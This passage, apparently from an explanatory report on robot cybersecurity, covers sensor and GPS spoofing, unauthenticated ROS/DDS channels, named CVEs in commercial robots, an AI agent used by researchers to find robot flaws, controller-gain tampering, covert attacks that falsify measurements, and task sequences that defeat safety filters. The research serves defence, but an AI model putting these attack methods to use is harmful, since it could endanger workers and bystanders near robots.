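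The survey also mentions an attack on optical flow, a method many drones use to estimate speed from how the ground appears to move in a camera's image. If an attacker moves the pattern the camera sees, a hovering drone can correct for drift that isn't there and start to move. Feng and colleagues report that such false speed readings can make drones unstable and cause them to crash. They also list attacks that change the apparent colour of a traffic light or add misleading road markings.

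A high success rate against one camera system doesn't reliably predict success against another. According to a daily.dev summary of research presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, some attacks on commercial sign recognition reached 100% success against a particular function but did not generalise. An important reason was a design that remembers signs by location, so hiding a sign for a moment presumably isn't enough if the car has already detected it. A warehouse robot could be an easier target, because the lighting is steady and the robot passes the same shelf many times a day, so an attacker can keep adjusting the scene.

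### Disturbing the clock

Accurate sensor readings can produce a wrong result if their timestamps are wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot is turning at about 57 degrees per second and the timestamps on its laser data are off by a tenth of a second. A person five metres away would appear half a metre to one side of their true position. If the robot were driving straight at 1.5 metres per second, the same timing error would shift the person's apparent position by 15 centimetres.

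Feng and colleagues describe how electromagnetic interference, or tampering with a chip's clock pins, can briefly shorten or lengthen the processor's clock cycle. The processor may then corrupt data or skip an instruction. Cameras, LiDAR and joint sensors can also fall out of sync, so an AI model chooses its next movement based on old or inconsistent observations. A motor controller that responds late may correct an error that no longer exists, overshoot and start to oscillate.

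They give no distances or success rates for these attacks on working robots, and an attacker needs physical access to reach the pins. A robot that sets its clock by GPS could be attacked from further away, because a GPS receiver calculates time as well as position, and a spoofed signal could make that time false.

### When sensors check each other

Most robots combine readings from several sensors, a method called sensor fusion. The simplest version is a weighted average. If sensor A has a weight of 0.8 and sensor B has a weight of 0.2, the estimated position is 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*, where *a* and *b* are their readings. An error of one metre in A moves the estimate by 0.8 metres, while the same error in B moves it by 0.2 metres.

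Engineers normally choose the weights from each sensor's expected noise. If A is typically wrong by 5 centimetres and B by 10, and their errors are independent, the best weight for A is 10²/(5² + 10²), or 0.8. The weighted average then has a typical error of about 4.5 centimetres, which is smaller than either sensor's alone. But the formula does not account for deliberate errors, and an attacker gains most by spoofing the sensor that is normally more accurate.

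Comparing the readings before averaging them gives better protection. A and B will usually differ by about 11 centimetres, so a sudden gap of one metre is easy to detect, although a slowly growing error may go unnoticed. With only two sensors, the gap doesn't show which one is wrong. With three independent sensors measuring the same thing, the robot can use the middle reading. A single false reading then can't move the result outside the range of the other two.

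Self-driving cars commonly use a Kalman filter, which recalculates the weights with each new measurement. In one dimension, the weight given to a new measurement is *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the uncertainty of the current estimate and *R* is that of the measurement, both expressed as variances. The filter moves its estimate toward the measurement by that fraction of the difference between them. A separate test usually rejects or limits measurements that are too far from the estimate.

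Shen and colleagues tested whether this protects a car from GPS spoofing and found that it usually did. They used the fusion software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that combines GPS, LiDAR and motion sensors. Even with the strongest attack they could construct, 71% of the resulting position errors were below 50 centimetres. Pushing a car off the road took an error of more than 90 centimetres, and moving it into the oncoming lane took 2.4 metres.

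The protection failed when the filter was unusually uncertain. *P* was then larger, so the false GPS position pulled the estimate further from the true one. Soon the correct LiDAR position was so far from the estimate that the software rejected it as an error. GPS then dominated the estimate, and the error grew exponentially. In the FusionRipper attack, the attacker follows the car, waits for such a moment and then rapidly increases the false GPS offset.

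In tests on six recorded drives, an attack lasting up to two minutes succeeded at least 97% of the time in taking the car off the road and 91.3% of the time in putting it on the wrong side. Those rates assume the best attack settings for each drive. With settings chosen beforehand, they fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. Because the tests used recorded data, no real car left the road, but simulating the car's steering response changed the rates by less than 4%. The attacker must also drive behind the car and track its position accurately.

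FusionRipper showed that these cars relied entirely on localisation software for their lane position. A camera could have seen the lane markings, but the perception software was designed to detect obstacles. In Synced (2021), the first author recommended camera-based lane detection and an emergency stop as short-term measures. The team had warned 29 companies, of which 17 had started investigating and one was working on a fix. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) revisits the problem by examining how cruising, accelerating and turning affect GPS spoofing.

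Cross-checking works best when the sensors rely on different physics and an attacker can't easily reach both. Feng and colleagues give the example of a camera that indicates a sudden change of speed while the motion sensor measures no acceleration. The warehouse robot could also compare each sweep of its scanner with the one before. A person who appears to jump from two metres away to six between sweeps 30 milliseconds apart would have to be moving at more than 130 metres per second. This check would catch the start of the attack, but not a false reading that was already present when the person came into view.

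Sensors that look independent may share a weakness. Two gyroscopes of the same model can respond to the same sound, and two cameras can record the same projected sign. Adding a second LiDAR may not help, because makers avoid overlapping scans to prevent interference, so only one LiDAR may cover the area where a person is standing. Feng and colleagues describe a less obvious link between sensors. A car can use GPS data to correct its LiDAR scans for its own movement, so false GPS data may make it miss an obstacle even though nobody has tampered with the LiDAR. If sensors share a clock, a false time signal can similarly affect all of them.

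The effect of an attack also depends on which sensor the vehicle relies on most. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how hiding an object from LiDAR can lead to a collision if the vehicle gives LiDAR more weight than its other sensors and the attacker keeps the object hidden almost continuously at close range. Letting the camera force a stop on its own would prevent this, but it would also cause more false stops. Surve and colleagues caution that researchers typically test sensor defences against one kind of attack at a time, so a defence that works against a single spoofed sensor may not work against coordinated attacks on several.

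## How do attackers get into a robot's computers and internal network?

An attacker who gets into a robot's computers can falsify every sensor's readings at once, without a laser or loudspeaker, by changing the data after the sensors produce it. They can also send commands to the wheels. Breaking in often takes less skill than spoofing a LiDAR. Attackers could get into several of the robots below without a password, or with one that was the same on every unit.

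### From an open service to the motors

A service is a program that waits for other devices to connect to it. The warehouse robot would have several, such as a web dashboard for the operator, a remote login for engineers and the middleware itself. Attacks on robots tend to follow the same route:

1. The attacker gets within reach of a service, by joining a network it listens on or by coming within Bluetooth range.
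2. The service accepts the attacker's request because it doesn't ask for a password, has a factory password or contains a programming error.
3. The attacker uses the service to run a program of their own. If the service has root access, so does that program. Otherwise the attacker needs a second flaw to get it.
4. With root access, the attacker also gets the passwords and keys stored on the computer.
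5. The attacker moves the robot by sending commands through its own control software.

The last step explains why an attacker doesn't have to be a roboticist. The makers have already built the system that turns a command such as "drive forward" into wheel movements, and the attacker can use it.

A real product similar to the warehouse robot had weaknesses at several of these steps. The Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots makes wheeled robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses, and in June 2020 the Spanish security company Alias Robotics published a series of flaws in them. The robots' wireless access point had a built-in password, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269* (2020), a record in a European database of flaws. Anyone who joined that network could reach the robot's internal ROS messages, which GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) lists as exposed on every network connection,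 wired or wireless. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020) describes how the robot's data service used access tokens computed from publicly available default passwords, which helped anyone on the robot's network copy its stored maps of the building.

These flaws are old, so they don't show whether the robots the company sells now are vulnerable. For the MiR100 model, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10275* (2020) lists software version 2.8.1.1 and earlier as affected. The flaws do show that industrial robots, and not only cheap robot dogs, have shipped with this kind of opening.

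### Why a robot's programs trust each other

In the basic form of ROS, programs don't authenticate each other and any program may publish on any topic, according to *Privaros* (2020), a paper on delivery drones. In its example, a malicious program publishes an obstacle-free video under the real camera's name. The obstacle detector accepts the video, and the drone flies into a building.

This openness lets engineers record a drive, play the recording back under the names of the real sensors and test new navigation software without moving the robot. They can also replace one company's laser driver with another's without changing the rest of the software, as long as the messages have the same name and format. Both work because the receiving program does not check where a message came from. This was reasonable when ROS ran mostly in research laboratories and everyone on the network was a colleague.

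By default, ROS 2 still lets any program on the local network connect to the robot's programs. When a program starts, ROS 2's messaging software, DDS, announces it to the network and connects it to other programs that use the same topics. An intruder's laptop on that network can announce itself in the same way. Robots that share a network can use different domain numbers to avoid receiving each other's messages, but these numbers aren't secret, and an intruder can use the same ones.

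In the warehouse, Nav2 sends a speed command every 50 milliseconds. If an intruder sends one every 10 milliseconds on the same topic, and the wheel controller follows the newest command, each Nav2 command lasts about 5 milliseconds on average before the intruder's next one replaces it. The intruder then sets the robot's speed roughly 90% of the time without having broken into any of its computers.

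Nav2's software filter won't stop an intruder who publishes false commands on the topic that carries commands from the filter to the wheels, because the filter never receives them. The speed limits in the robot's description file still apply, and the scanner's wired stop still works.

### The Go2's unguarded channel

A false speed command lasts only until the next command arrives. The Unitree Go2, the robot dog with the ten flaws, had a more serious problem, CVE-2026-27509, which meant that a message sent over DDS could give the sender root access. Laflamme (2026), one of the two people who found the flaw, explains in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that the robot had a channel for custom programmed actions. A program on the robot took code from this channel and ran it as root without checking who had sent it.

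Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng received their Go2 on 24 October 2025 and found the flaw two days later. To study the software, they installed an old version and logged in with UniPwn, a Bluetooth exploit that IEEE Spectrum had reported in four Unitree models. An attacker would need only a way to send DDS messages to the robot, not that login.

When the two researchers reported the flaw, Unitree asked them to test it on a newer version, V1.1.11. The attack no longer worked because Unitree had closed off the DDS topics involved. But the program that ran the code was still there, and the same day they found another way to reach it, by altering the ready-made actions stored in the owner's phone app. This second route became CVE-2026-27510. Fixes commonly fail this way, by blocking one route to an unsafe program without making the program itself safe.

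Laflamme and Peng could trigger both attacks with a button on the robot's handheld controller. This made the access persistent, so an attacker who had been on the network once could plant code for someone to trigger later from the controller.

Laflamme lists V1.1.7, V1.1.8, V1.1.9 and the EDU edition of V1.1.11 as vulnerable to the DDS flaw, and says other versions and products may be too. Unitree told him that V1.1.13, released in February 2026, contains patches. He expects the EDU edition to keep the DDS flaw because of its purpose. Its buyers are researchers and teachers, many of whom presumably chose it to send the robot their own code. It isn't obvious why giving owners this access requires giving it to everyone on their Wi-Fi, since Unitree could require a login.

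Unitree's G1 humanoid has the same kind of problem as the Go2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports two ways to gain root access on the G1, one of which starts over Bluetooth.

### Locking out the operator

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics, and its users include armed forces and security teams. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, has published three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises all three.

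One of them, CVE-2026-12989, is a missing login that let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page, watch through its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and send commands, including the emergency stop. Another, CVE-2026-12990, let a person with a modified copy of the app join the real operator's session without the operator noticing.

The flaw that lets an attacker shut out the operator has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) attributes it to the app and the robot not using cryptography to check that the messages between them are genuine and unaltered. An attacker on the local network can trick the two devices into sending their traffic through the attacker's computer. The attacker then disconnects the operator by blocking their messages, and opens a new connection to the robot. The operator can't regain control while the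 attacker keeps blocking.

This is worse than an intruder competing with the operator for control, because people tend to assume that someone can always take over by hand if a robot misbehaves. Here that person depends on the same unprotected link as the attacker. An emergency stop sent from the app would presumably fail for the same reason, so somebody would have to walk up to a moving robot to switch it off. On the warehouse robot, the scanner's wired stop would still work.

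All three attacks require access to the robot's network, so a strong Wi-Fi password makes them much harder. But the password would be the only protection, and it fails once the attacker learns it or controls a laptop already connected to the network. Modern Robotics wrote in December 2026 that INCIBE's advisory still listed no solution.

### What SROS2 protects

The maker can fix much of this by requiring the robot's programs to authenticate themselves. *SROS* (White and Christensen, 2016) proposed three additions to the original ROS: encryption of all messages, rules about which program may use which topic, and operating-system profiles that limit what each program can do on the computer. In ROS 2, the successor to the first two additions is SROS2, a set of tools for using the security features of DDS. The standard reference is *SROS2* (2022), by Mayoral-Vilches, White, Caiazza and Arguedas.

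With SROS2, the robot's owner acts as a certificate authority, a party that vouches for identities. Each program, or group of programs, gets a secret key, a certificate signed by the owner, and a signed list of permissions. The navigation software's list might allow it to read laser data and publish speed commands, while the camera driver's list allows it only to publish images. When two programs connect, they exchange certificates and prove that they hold the matching secret keys. They then check each other's permissions and agree on keys to protect their messages.

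On the warehouse robot, this would stop the intruder who sends a speed command every 10 milliseconds, because they have no certificate. It would also limit the damage from some break-ins. An attacker who takes over the camera driver could still publish false images, but the wheel controller would reject speed commands from it.

The owner has to switch SROS2 on. Even then, a program that can't find its security files will start without protection unless the owner also chooses the stricter setting. Someone also has to write the permissions. A robot can have dozens of programs, and a permission that is too narrow can stop the robot from working, so an engineer may well allow everything. A hijacked camera driver could then drive the wheels, as it could without SROS2, even though the messages would still be encrypted.

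Researchers have also found weaknesses in the design of SROS2. The standard behind it had programs exchange their permission lists unencrypted when they first connected. White and other researchers pointed out in *Network Reconnaissance and Vulnerability Excavation of Secure DDS Systems* (2019) that an eavesdropper could use the lists to work out which program controls what, and so which one to attack. In *On the (In)security of Secure ROS2* (2022), Deng, Xu and colleagues built a formal model of how secured ROS 2 programs communicate and searched it automatically for sequences of events that break the security rules. They found several and reproduced them on simulated and physical robots, where an attacker could gain permissions that the owner had not granted. Mayoral-Vilches, the first author of the SROS2 paper, accepts the result, and a later paper with Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, *Cybersecurity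 AI* (2026), describes the flaws as architectural. This suggests that correcting a few lines of code would not be enough.

If the owner replaces a program's permission list with a stricter one, the signature on the old list is still valid. The program can therefore keep its former rights by presenting the old list until that list expires, unless the robot has a way to revoke it.

Stolen keys are probably the bigger worry in practice. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (2025), Sakib, Romano Martinez and colleagues planted malicious code in a software package. The code copied an autonomous vehicle's security keys and sent them out. With those keys, an attacker can join the network as a legitimate program, and the encryption then protects the attacker's messages too. An attacker with root access can get the keys more directly, because they are files on the robot's computer.

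SROS2 is well worth switching on against an intruder on the local network, but it doesn't protect a web dashboard without a password or a robot whose computer the attacker already controls. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) makes the general point that authentication at one layer doesn't automatically extend to the layers next to it.

### An AI agent as the burglar

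For years, obscurity gave robots some protection, because an attacker had to learn about ROS, embedded computers and radio links, and most criminals had easier targets. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI has removed this protection. They tested three consumer robots with CAI, an AI agent for finding security flaws, and reported 38 flaws, rating 30 of them high or critical.

| Robot | Flaws | A way in | Not proven |
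|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | a debugging service that gives root access to anyone on the local network | – |
| Hypershell X, a motorised exoskeleton that helps people walk | 12 | a Bluetooth link that accepts commands from anyone in range | two flaws, identified only by reading the app's code |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Bluetooth commands and software updates accepted without authentication | one data leak, seen once and never again |

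The researchers gave the agent only the name of each product. On the lawnmower, it scanned the local network, found the debugging service and used it to get root access. It then found a password in the robot's files that was shared by the whole fleet. The lawnmower runs ROS 2, but the agent got in without attacking it, so SROS2 would not have kept the agent out. On the window cleaner, the agent reverse-engineered the phone app, worked out the format of the Bluetooth commands and confirmed 16 commands on the robot, including motor control.

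A person supervised every assessment, guided the process and stepped in when a test reached a maker's cloud servers, although CAI found the flaws "in an automated manner" according to the abstract. The researchers themselves also scored the severity of the flaws. Someone with no knowledge of security might have had less success with the same tool.

The claims about speed are shaky too. According to the abstract, finding the flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, but the paper's own estimate is 33 hours for human experts, against about 7 for the agent. That is still a large gain, nearly fivefold, though the authors acknowledge that their times aren't controlled measurements. Their best comparison is a separate human team that examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours, so these robots were evidently easy to break into with or without AI.

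The findings about physical harm are mostly untested. A possible programming error in the exoskeleton might reverse a motor setting while someone is wearing it, but nobody produced a working attack. The paper also doesn't describe anyone switching off the window cleaner's suction while it was hanging on a window, although the unprotected commands make this plausible.

The authors have a stake in the result. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and sells a protection product called the Robot Immune System. The paper concludes that robots need defensive AI agents and proposes developing the Robot Immune System toward that goal. A European Union project named after the product provided part of the funding. Laflamme and Peng, who found the Go2 flaw, are also authors, as outside collaborators. IOActive (2026) agrees that the expertise barrier "no longer exists", but it is a security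 company that employs another author, so its support is hardly independent.

Still, the basic claim is believable, because the agent used well-known techniques against simple mistakes, and AI systems have been improving quickly at much harder searches. Modern Robotics reports that in December 2026 the AI company Anthropic showed its Claude models finding 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints, along with more than a hundred new bugs in one part of the Linux kernel. Anthropic has a product to promote, but Linux maintainers are patching those bugs, which is better evidence than the company's word. Many robots run Linux, so flaws of this kind matter for robot security even if nobody was looking for a way into a robot.

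Makers can use the same tools to test a robot before they sell it, and such an agent would probably have found the lawnmower's debugging service in an afternoon. But at least one maker, Hypershell, told the researchers who contacted it that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports or outside security research.

### What the flaw counts leave out

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It lists known flaws in robots, in drones and in the AI software they use. Modern Robotics gives the main results of the group's first analysis, based on data up to 16 November:

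| Records counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All records assessed | 897 of 1,134 (79%) open to attack over a network or from nearby |
| Robot-specific records | 167 of 255 (65%) open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user |
| Robot-specific records | 127 of 255 (50%) with confirmed evidence of a fix |
| Robot-specific records | 81 of 255 (32%) with possible serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgement |

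The 79% comes from a set of records that includes drones and AI software, and only 255 of the records are specific to robots. About half of the robot flaws have no reported fix, though makers may have repaired some without telling anyone. For AI software, 90% of flaws have a reported fix, and it seems unlikely that unreported repairs alone explain a gap that large. Slow and missing patches are a separate problem that belongs with updates and maintenance.

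VicOne, a company that sells robot security, helped to build the database. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Community "vendor-neutral", but the Community's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, says that the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organise the Community's Robotic Hacking Village. The records are open, so anyone can check the counts, but VicOne's involvement is a reason to be more careful with the 81 records that the group judged dangerous.

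A bigger problem is that such a database mostly records errors in particular versions of a product, which the maker can correct in the next version. The missing login on the Vision 60 is an error of this kind. But a laser can hide a pedestrian from a LiDAR that is working as designed, because the weakness lies in how the sensor measures distance. A sound that disturbs a gyroscope and a slightly altered controller setting that makes an arm swing too far don't fit the pattern either. These attacks mostly appear in research papers, so someone who counted only database records could conclude that they hardly exist.

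The count of physical attacks is also a poor guide to how often people tamper with robots. Only 8 of the 1,134 recorded flaws require an attacker to touch the hardware, but a technician who opens the cover and changes the calibration is using the robot as intended, so there is no flaw to record.

Counts that rely on CVE numbers also leave out many software flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws they found, because they think the CVE system mainly gives researchers credit and does little to get products repaired. Researchers also need access to a robot before they can examine it. Laflamme and Peng bought theirs with their own money, which is easier with a robot dog than with a large industrial machine, so a long list of flaws may reflect a robot's low price as much as its poor security.

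A recorded software flaw doesn't establish what an attacker could make the robot do. In *CPExploiter*, Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues reviewed studies of cyberattacks on drones and found that 76.3% stopped after finding and confirming the flaw, without testing whether the attack could cause a meaningful physical effect. Root access may let an attacker move a robot dangerously, but the result also depends on the controllers, the speed limits and any independent mechanism for stopping the motors.

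## What harm can be done through the control loop?

An intruder with root access can send a robot false commands, but somebody may notice when the robot goes somewhere it shouldn't. The intruder can also leave the commands alone and change how the robot carries them out. For example, changing one number in an arm's controller can make the arm swing too far, even though the planner's commands and the sensor readings are correct.

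### How a controller corrects an error

A feedback controller compares a measured value with its target, called the set point, and uses the difference, called the error, to adjust the motor. If the warehouse robot's wheels should turn at 15 radians per second but are turning at 14, the error is 1 radian per second.

Industrial arms commonly use PID control (proportional, integral, derivative) for each joint. The motor command *u* is the sum of three terms, where *e* is the error:

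*u* = *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (the sum of *e* over time) + *K*₃ × (the rate at which *e* is changing)

The three *K*s are gains, stored numbers that set the strength of each term. The proportional term pushes harder when the error is larger. On its own it often leaves a small error, because its push shrinks with the error and becomes too weak to overcome friction. The integral term adds up past errors, so its push keeps growing until a persistent small error is gone. The derivative term reduces the push when the error is shrinking fast, as a driver brakes before reaching a stop line.

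### Why one number matters

In a simpler controller, each step corrects a fraction *K* (the gain) of the error, so the remaining error is (1 − *K*) times the old one. The table shows this for an arm joint that starts 10 degrees from its target.

| *K* | Error multiplied by | Error after one to four steps (degrees) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | settles smoothly |
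| 1.8 | −0.8 | −8, 6.4, −5.1, 4.1 | overshoots and rings, then settles |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | −11, 12.1, −13.3, 14.6 | swings further each time |

Raising *K* from 1.8 to 2.1 changes just one number, by 17%. At 100 steps a second, the swings for *K* = 2.1 would double about every 0.07 seconds until the motor reached its limits. Real control loops have such thresholds too, although a real joint's threshold isn't exactly 2 because the joint has mass and friction. The speed limits in the robot's description file would cap the swings without ending them, since the arm can shake even when every command is within the limit.

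An attacker can also make the loop unstable by delaying the measurements, without changing *K*. If each correction is based on the reading from one step earlier, the loop is stable only for *K* below 1. A controller with *K* = 1.2 settles quickly with fresh readings, but its swings grow if the readings arrive one step (here, a hundredth of a second) late.

Multiplying the commands sent to the motors has much the same effect as changing the gain. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) tested this on two simulated walking robots, scaling the force at each joint by a fixed factor and searching for the most harmful combination. The four-legged robot walked much worse once the factors could differ from normal by 30%, and at 50% it tended to fall. The two-legged robot was unaffected even at 50%. Otomo and colleagues suggest that it had fallen so often in training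 that it had learned to recover. Neural networks controlled both robots, so the simple formula doesn't predict these results, and the effect of a given change evidently depends on the machine.

### Altered settings in a factory robot

The classic experiment on a real arm dates from 2017, when Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, took over an ABB IRB140. This arm has six joints, lifts six kilograms and works inside a cage. They broke into its main computer over the network, using built-in passwords and programming errors, most of which ABB has since fixed. They then worked out which settings an intruder could alter:

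| Setting | What it does | Possible result of altering it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gains | set how strongly the controller corrects errors | slow, inaccurate or unstable movement | one gain halved on the real arm |
| Smoothing filters | smooth the signals to the motors | overshoot and stronger vibration | reasoning |
| Arm and load data | give the weight and centre of gravity | too much force | reasoning |
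| Safety limits | set the manual-mode speed limit and the brake timing | movement too fast for a person nearby | reasoning |
| Calibration | relates sensor readings to joint positions | erratic movement when the arm starts | files prepared but not run |

A controller may use the load's stored weight to calculate part of the lifting force before any error appears in the arm's motion. Holding up a five-kilogram box takes about 49 newtons. If someone changes the stored weight to ten kilograms, the warehouse arm pushes up with about 98 newtons, and the box jumps until feedback brings it back down.

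ABB's controller encrypted its sensitive configuration files, but it derived the keys from each file's name and, in some cases, part of its content, so anyone who studied the software could reconstruct them. To test how tampering could affect accuracy, Quarta and colleagues halved the proportional gain of the first joint and had the arm move in a straight horizontal line. The arm strayed from its normal path by less than two millimetres. An error of that size wouldn't matter when a warehouse robot puts down a box, but it is enough to ruin the part in some machining work. Lowering the gain was also the milder change, because it usually makes a joint sluggish, while raising it tends to make the joint unstable.

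The team also altered the operator's handheld control panel, which loaded its software without checking a digital signature. The altered panel showed the robot in manual mode with its motors off when the robot was actually in automatic mode with its motors on. Someone who believed the screen could walk up to an arm that an attacker could start at any moment. No operators took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would be fooled. A careful operator could also check the mode on this controller's physical key switch. ABB's YuMi, an arm designed to work beside people without a cage, has that switch only in software. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but they found evidence in its code that an intruder could change the mode.

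Quarta and colleagues prepared the most destructive attack but did not run it. They made false calibration files meant to drive the joints past their physical limits and make the arm collapse on itself. They showed the files to the technician who normally operated the robot, who confirmed that they would wreck it, and they checked the control code themselves. Their conclusion is an informed judgement, and a controller that supervises speed and position might stop the arm first. The attacker could then only keep triggering the stop, which would reduce production time.

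Altered safety settings may not look suspicious, because a technician who finds an unusual speed limit may well assume that a colleague had a reason for it. In the same team's survey of 20 robot specialists, 60% had needed to customise the safety measures of their robots, though the survey is small and old.

### Hiding the change

An attacker who wants to do lasting damage has to avoid two kinds of detection. *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (De Sá, Carmo and Machado, 2016) calls an attack physically covert if a person watching the machine is unlikely to notice its effects, and cybernetically covert if monitoring software is unlikely to detect it.

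They simulated a physically covert attack on an electric motor whose controller used only the proportional and integral terms. The attacker was on the network between the two and knew what type of motor and controller they were, but not the numbers inside them. The attack had three steps:

1. Record the commands and measurements for two seconds each time the motor starts.
2. Search for the numbers that best reproduce the recording, which yields a model of the motor and its controller.
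3. Use the model to calculate how to alter the commands to get a chosen effect.

The attacker multiplied every command by about four, aiming to make the motor overshoot its set speed by 50% before settling. The motor overshot by 48.9%, and by 45.9% when the attacker had missed a fifth of the recorded data. A 50% overshoot would make the warehouse robot briefly drive at 2.25 metres per second instead of 1.5.

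A second attack was meant to keep the motor 10% below its set speed, and it did. The controller's integral term would normally remove such a lasting error, but the attacker's calculation cancels that term. With a fifth of the data missing, the motor ran 9.8% below the set speed. These results come from an idealised simulation with no network delay. The attack did not alter the measurements, so a program comparing the measured speed with the set speed would have detected the error immediately.

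To hide from software, an attacker must change the measurements as well as the commands, an idea that de Sá and colleagues credit to Smith. If the motor and the parts it moves respond linearly to a command *u* with a movement *G*(*u*), then adding a false command *a* produces *G*(*u*) + *G*(*a*). The attacker calculates *G*(*a*) and subtracts it from the measurement. The controller then receives *G*(*u*), as it would without an attack, so it doesn't correct the added movement.

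If the controller tells a joint to move to 30 degrees, an attacker can add 5 degrees to the command, so that the joint moves to 35, and then subtract the expected extra movement from the sensor reading, so that the controller receives 30. How well this hides the attack depends on how accurately the attacker's model predicts the extra movement. If the model overestimates it by a tenth, the reported angle is 29.5 degrees, and a sensitive monitor might detect the difference. An arm is harder to model than a single motor because its joints affect each other and its load changes.

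An attacker can avoid the modelling by replaying old data. In *CORMAND2*, Pu, He and colleagues (2024) first analysed more than three million network messages from seven industrial robots, built by six makers. Their automated attack then made the robots move incorrectly by altering their programs, and replayed recordings of their normal movements to deceive the system that supervises the factory. The replay also evaded existing attack detectors that rely on movement data. The attack worked on all seven robots.

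In this attack, the robot's controller correctly runs a bad program, so the attacker doesn't need to deceive it. In the warehouse, the fleet service would show an arm placing boxes normally while the real arm pushed them too close to the edge of the shelf. Someone standing next to the arm could see the difference if it was large enough and they knew where the boxes belonged.

More monitoring of the same data wouldn't help much. One remedy is to add an independent source. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) checks the reported joint angles against an overhead camera. Another is to make recordings go out of date. *Deception-Resistant Stochastic Manufacturing* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding controlled random variation to production.

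### How a safety filter changes a command

Nav2's safety filter corrects commands using fixed zones and a time to collision. Researchers have developed a more general kind, which makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the danger from growing too fast. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, describe the calculation, which the filter repeats at every control step. In simplified form, it chooses the *u* that minimises

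‖*u* − *u*_ref‖², subject to d*φ*/d*t* ≤ *ρ*(*φ*) and *u* ∈ *U*

- *u*_ref is the command from the planner, and *u* is the command the filter sends instead.
- ‖*u* − *u*_ref‖² is the size of the change, squared. Engineers can give some joints more weight than others.
- *φ* is the safety index, a number that is zero or below when the robot is safe and positive when it isn't. The simplest version is *d*_min − *d*, the required distance from an obstacle minus the actual distance.
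- d*φ*/d*t* is how fast the danger is growing, which depends on the robot's position and speed as well as on *u*.
- *ρ*(*φ*) is the fastest growth the filter allows. If it is negative, the danger has to shrink.
- *U* is the set of commands that the motors can carry out.

One common type of filter, the control barrier function filter, uses *ρ*(*φ*) = −*λφ*, where *λ* is a setting. Suppose the warehouse robot must stay half a metre from people and *λ* is 1 per second. The danger then grows at the speed of approach, and the filter limits that speed to *d* − 0.5 metres per second. At two metres from a person, the limit is 1.5 metres per second, so the planner's command goes through unchanged. At one metre, the filter reduces the command to 0.5 metres per second, and at half a metre the robot has to stop.

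Other types differ mainly in when they act and how fast they require the danger to shrink. The safe set algorithm (SSA) acts only when the robot reaches the boundary. Once the robot has crossed it, SSA requires *φ* to fall at a fixed rate *η*. The sublevel safe set algorithm also acts only from the boundary onward, but its required rate increases with *φ*. A robot near several obstacles may be unable to satisfy every constraint at once, so all three types have relaxed versions that can partly violate a constraint in exchange for a penalty. A seventh filter, projected SSA, first finds the smallest violation that makes a solution possible and then the smallest change to the command.

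The mathematics guarantees that the chosen command satisfies the constraint whenever a solution exists, but not that the robot avoids a collision. An arm can't change speed instantly, so its filter must account for speed, for instance with *φ* = *d*_min − *d* + *kv*, where *v* is the speed toward the obstacle and *k* is another setting. To make *φ* fall at rate *η*, the arm must brake at (*v* + *η*)/*k*.

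Suppose *d*_min is 10 centimetres, *k* is 0.1 seconds and *η* is 0.2 metres per second. An SSA filter first engages when the hand is 12 centimetres from a shelf and moving toward it at two metres per second. The filter starts by braking at 22 metres per second squared, but brakes less hard as the hand slows. After a tenth of a second, the hand hits the shelf at 0.6 metres per second. The filter satisfies its constraint until the collision because the danger index falls the whole time. Steady braking at the initial rate would have stopped the hand in about nine centimetres.

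A larger *η* would stop the hand in time but would require harder braking. At 1 metre per second, the filter would need to brake at 30 metres per second squared. If the joint can brake at only 27, the calculation has no solution. In this example, only values of *η* between about 0.5 and 0.7 work. If the filter had engaged when the hand was 30 centimetres away, where *φ* reaches zero at this speed, the original *η* of 0.2 would have been enough.

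### Harmless tasks in a harmful order

Whether a filter works can therefore depend on where the arm is and how fast it is moving when the filter engages. A user can influence both by giving the robot something else to do first. In October 2026, Bao and colleagues presented SIREN, a program that searches for such tasks. For a robot that has to move its hand from A to B, it looks for an extra goal C that meets three conditions:

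1. The robot can go from A to B safely.
2. It can also go from A to C safely.
3. If it goes from C to B, it fails, either by colliding or by getting stuck.

The attacker inserts a goal for the robot to reach, without spoofing a sensor, altering a setting or breaking into a computer. In one example, an obstacle was in front of a humanoid's chest, and the right arm had to move from below it to the robot's left side. The inserted goal was to the right of the obstacle. From there, the arm approached the obstacle so fast that the SSA filter engaged but couldn't turn it away in time. Raising *η* defeated the attack at first. Raising it further made the attack work again, because the part of the arm nearest the obstacle switched between the wrist and the elbow, and the motors couldn't produce the required response.

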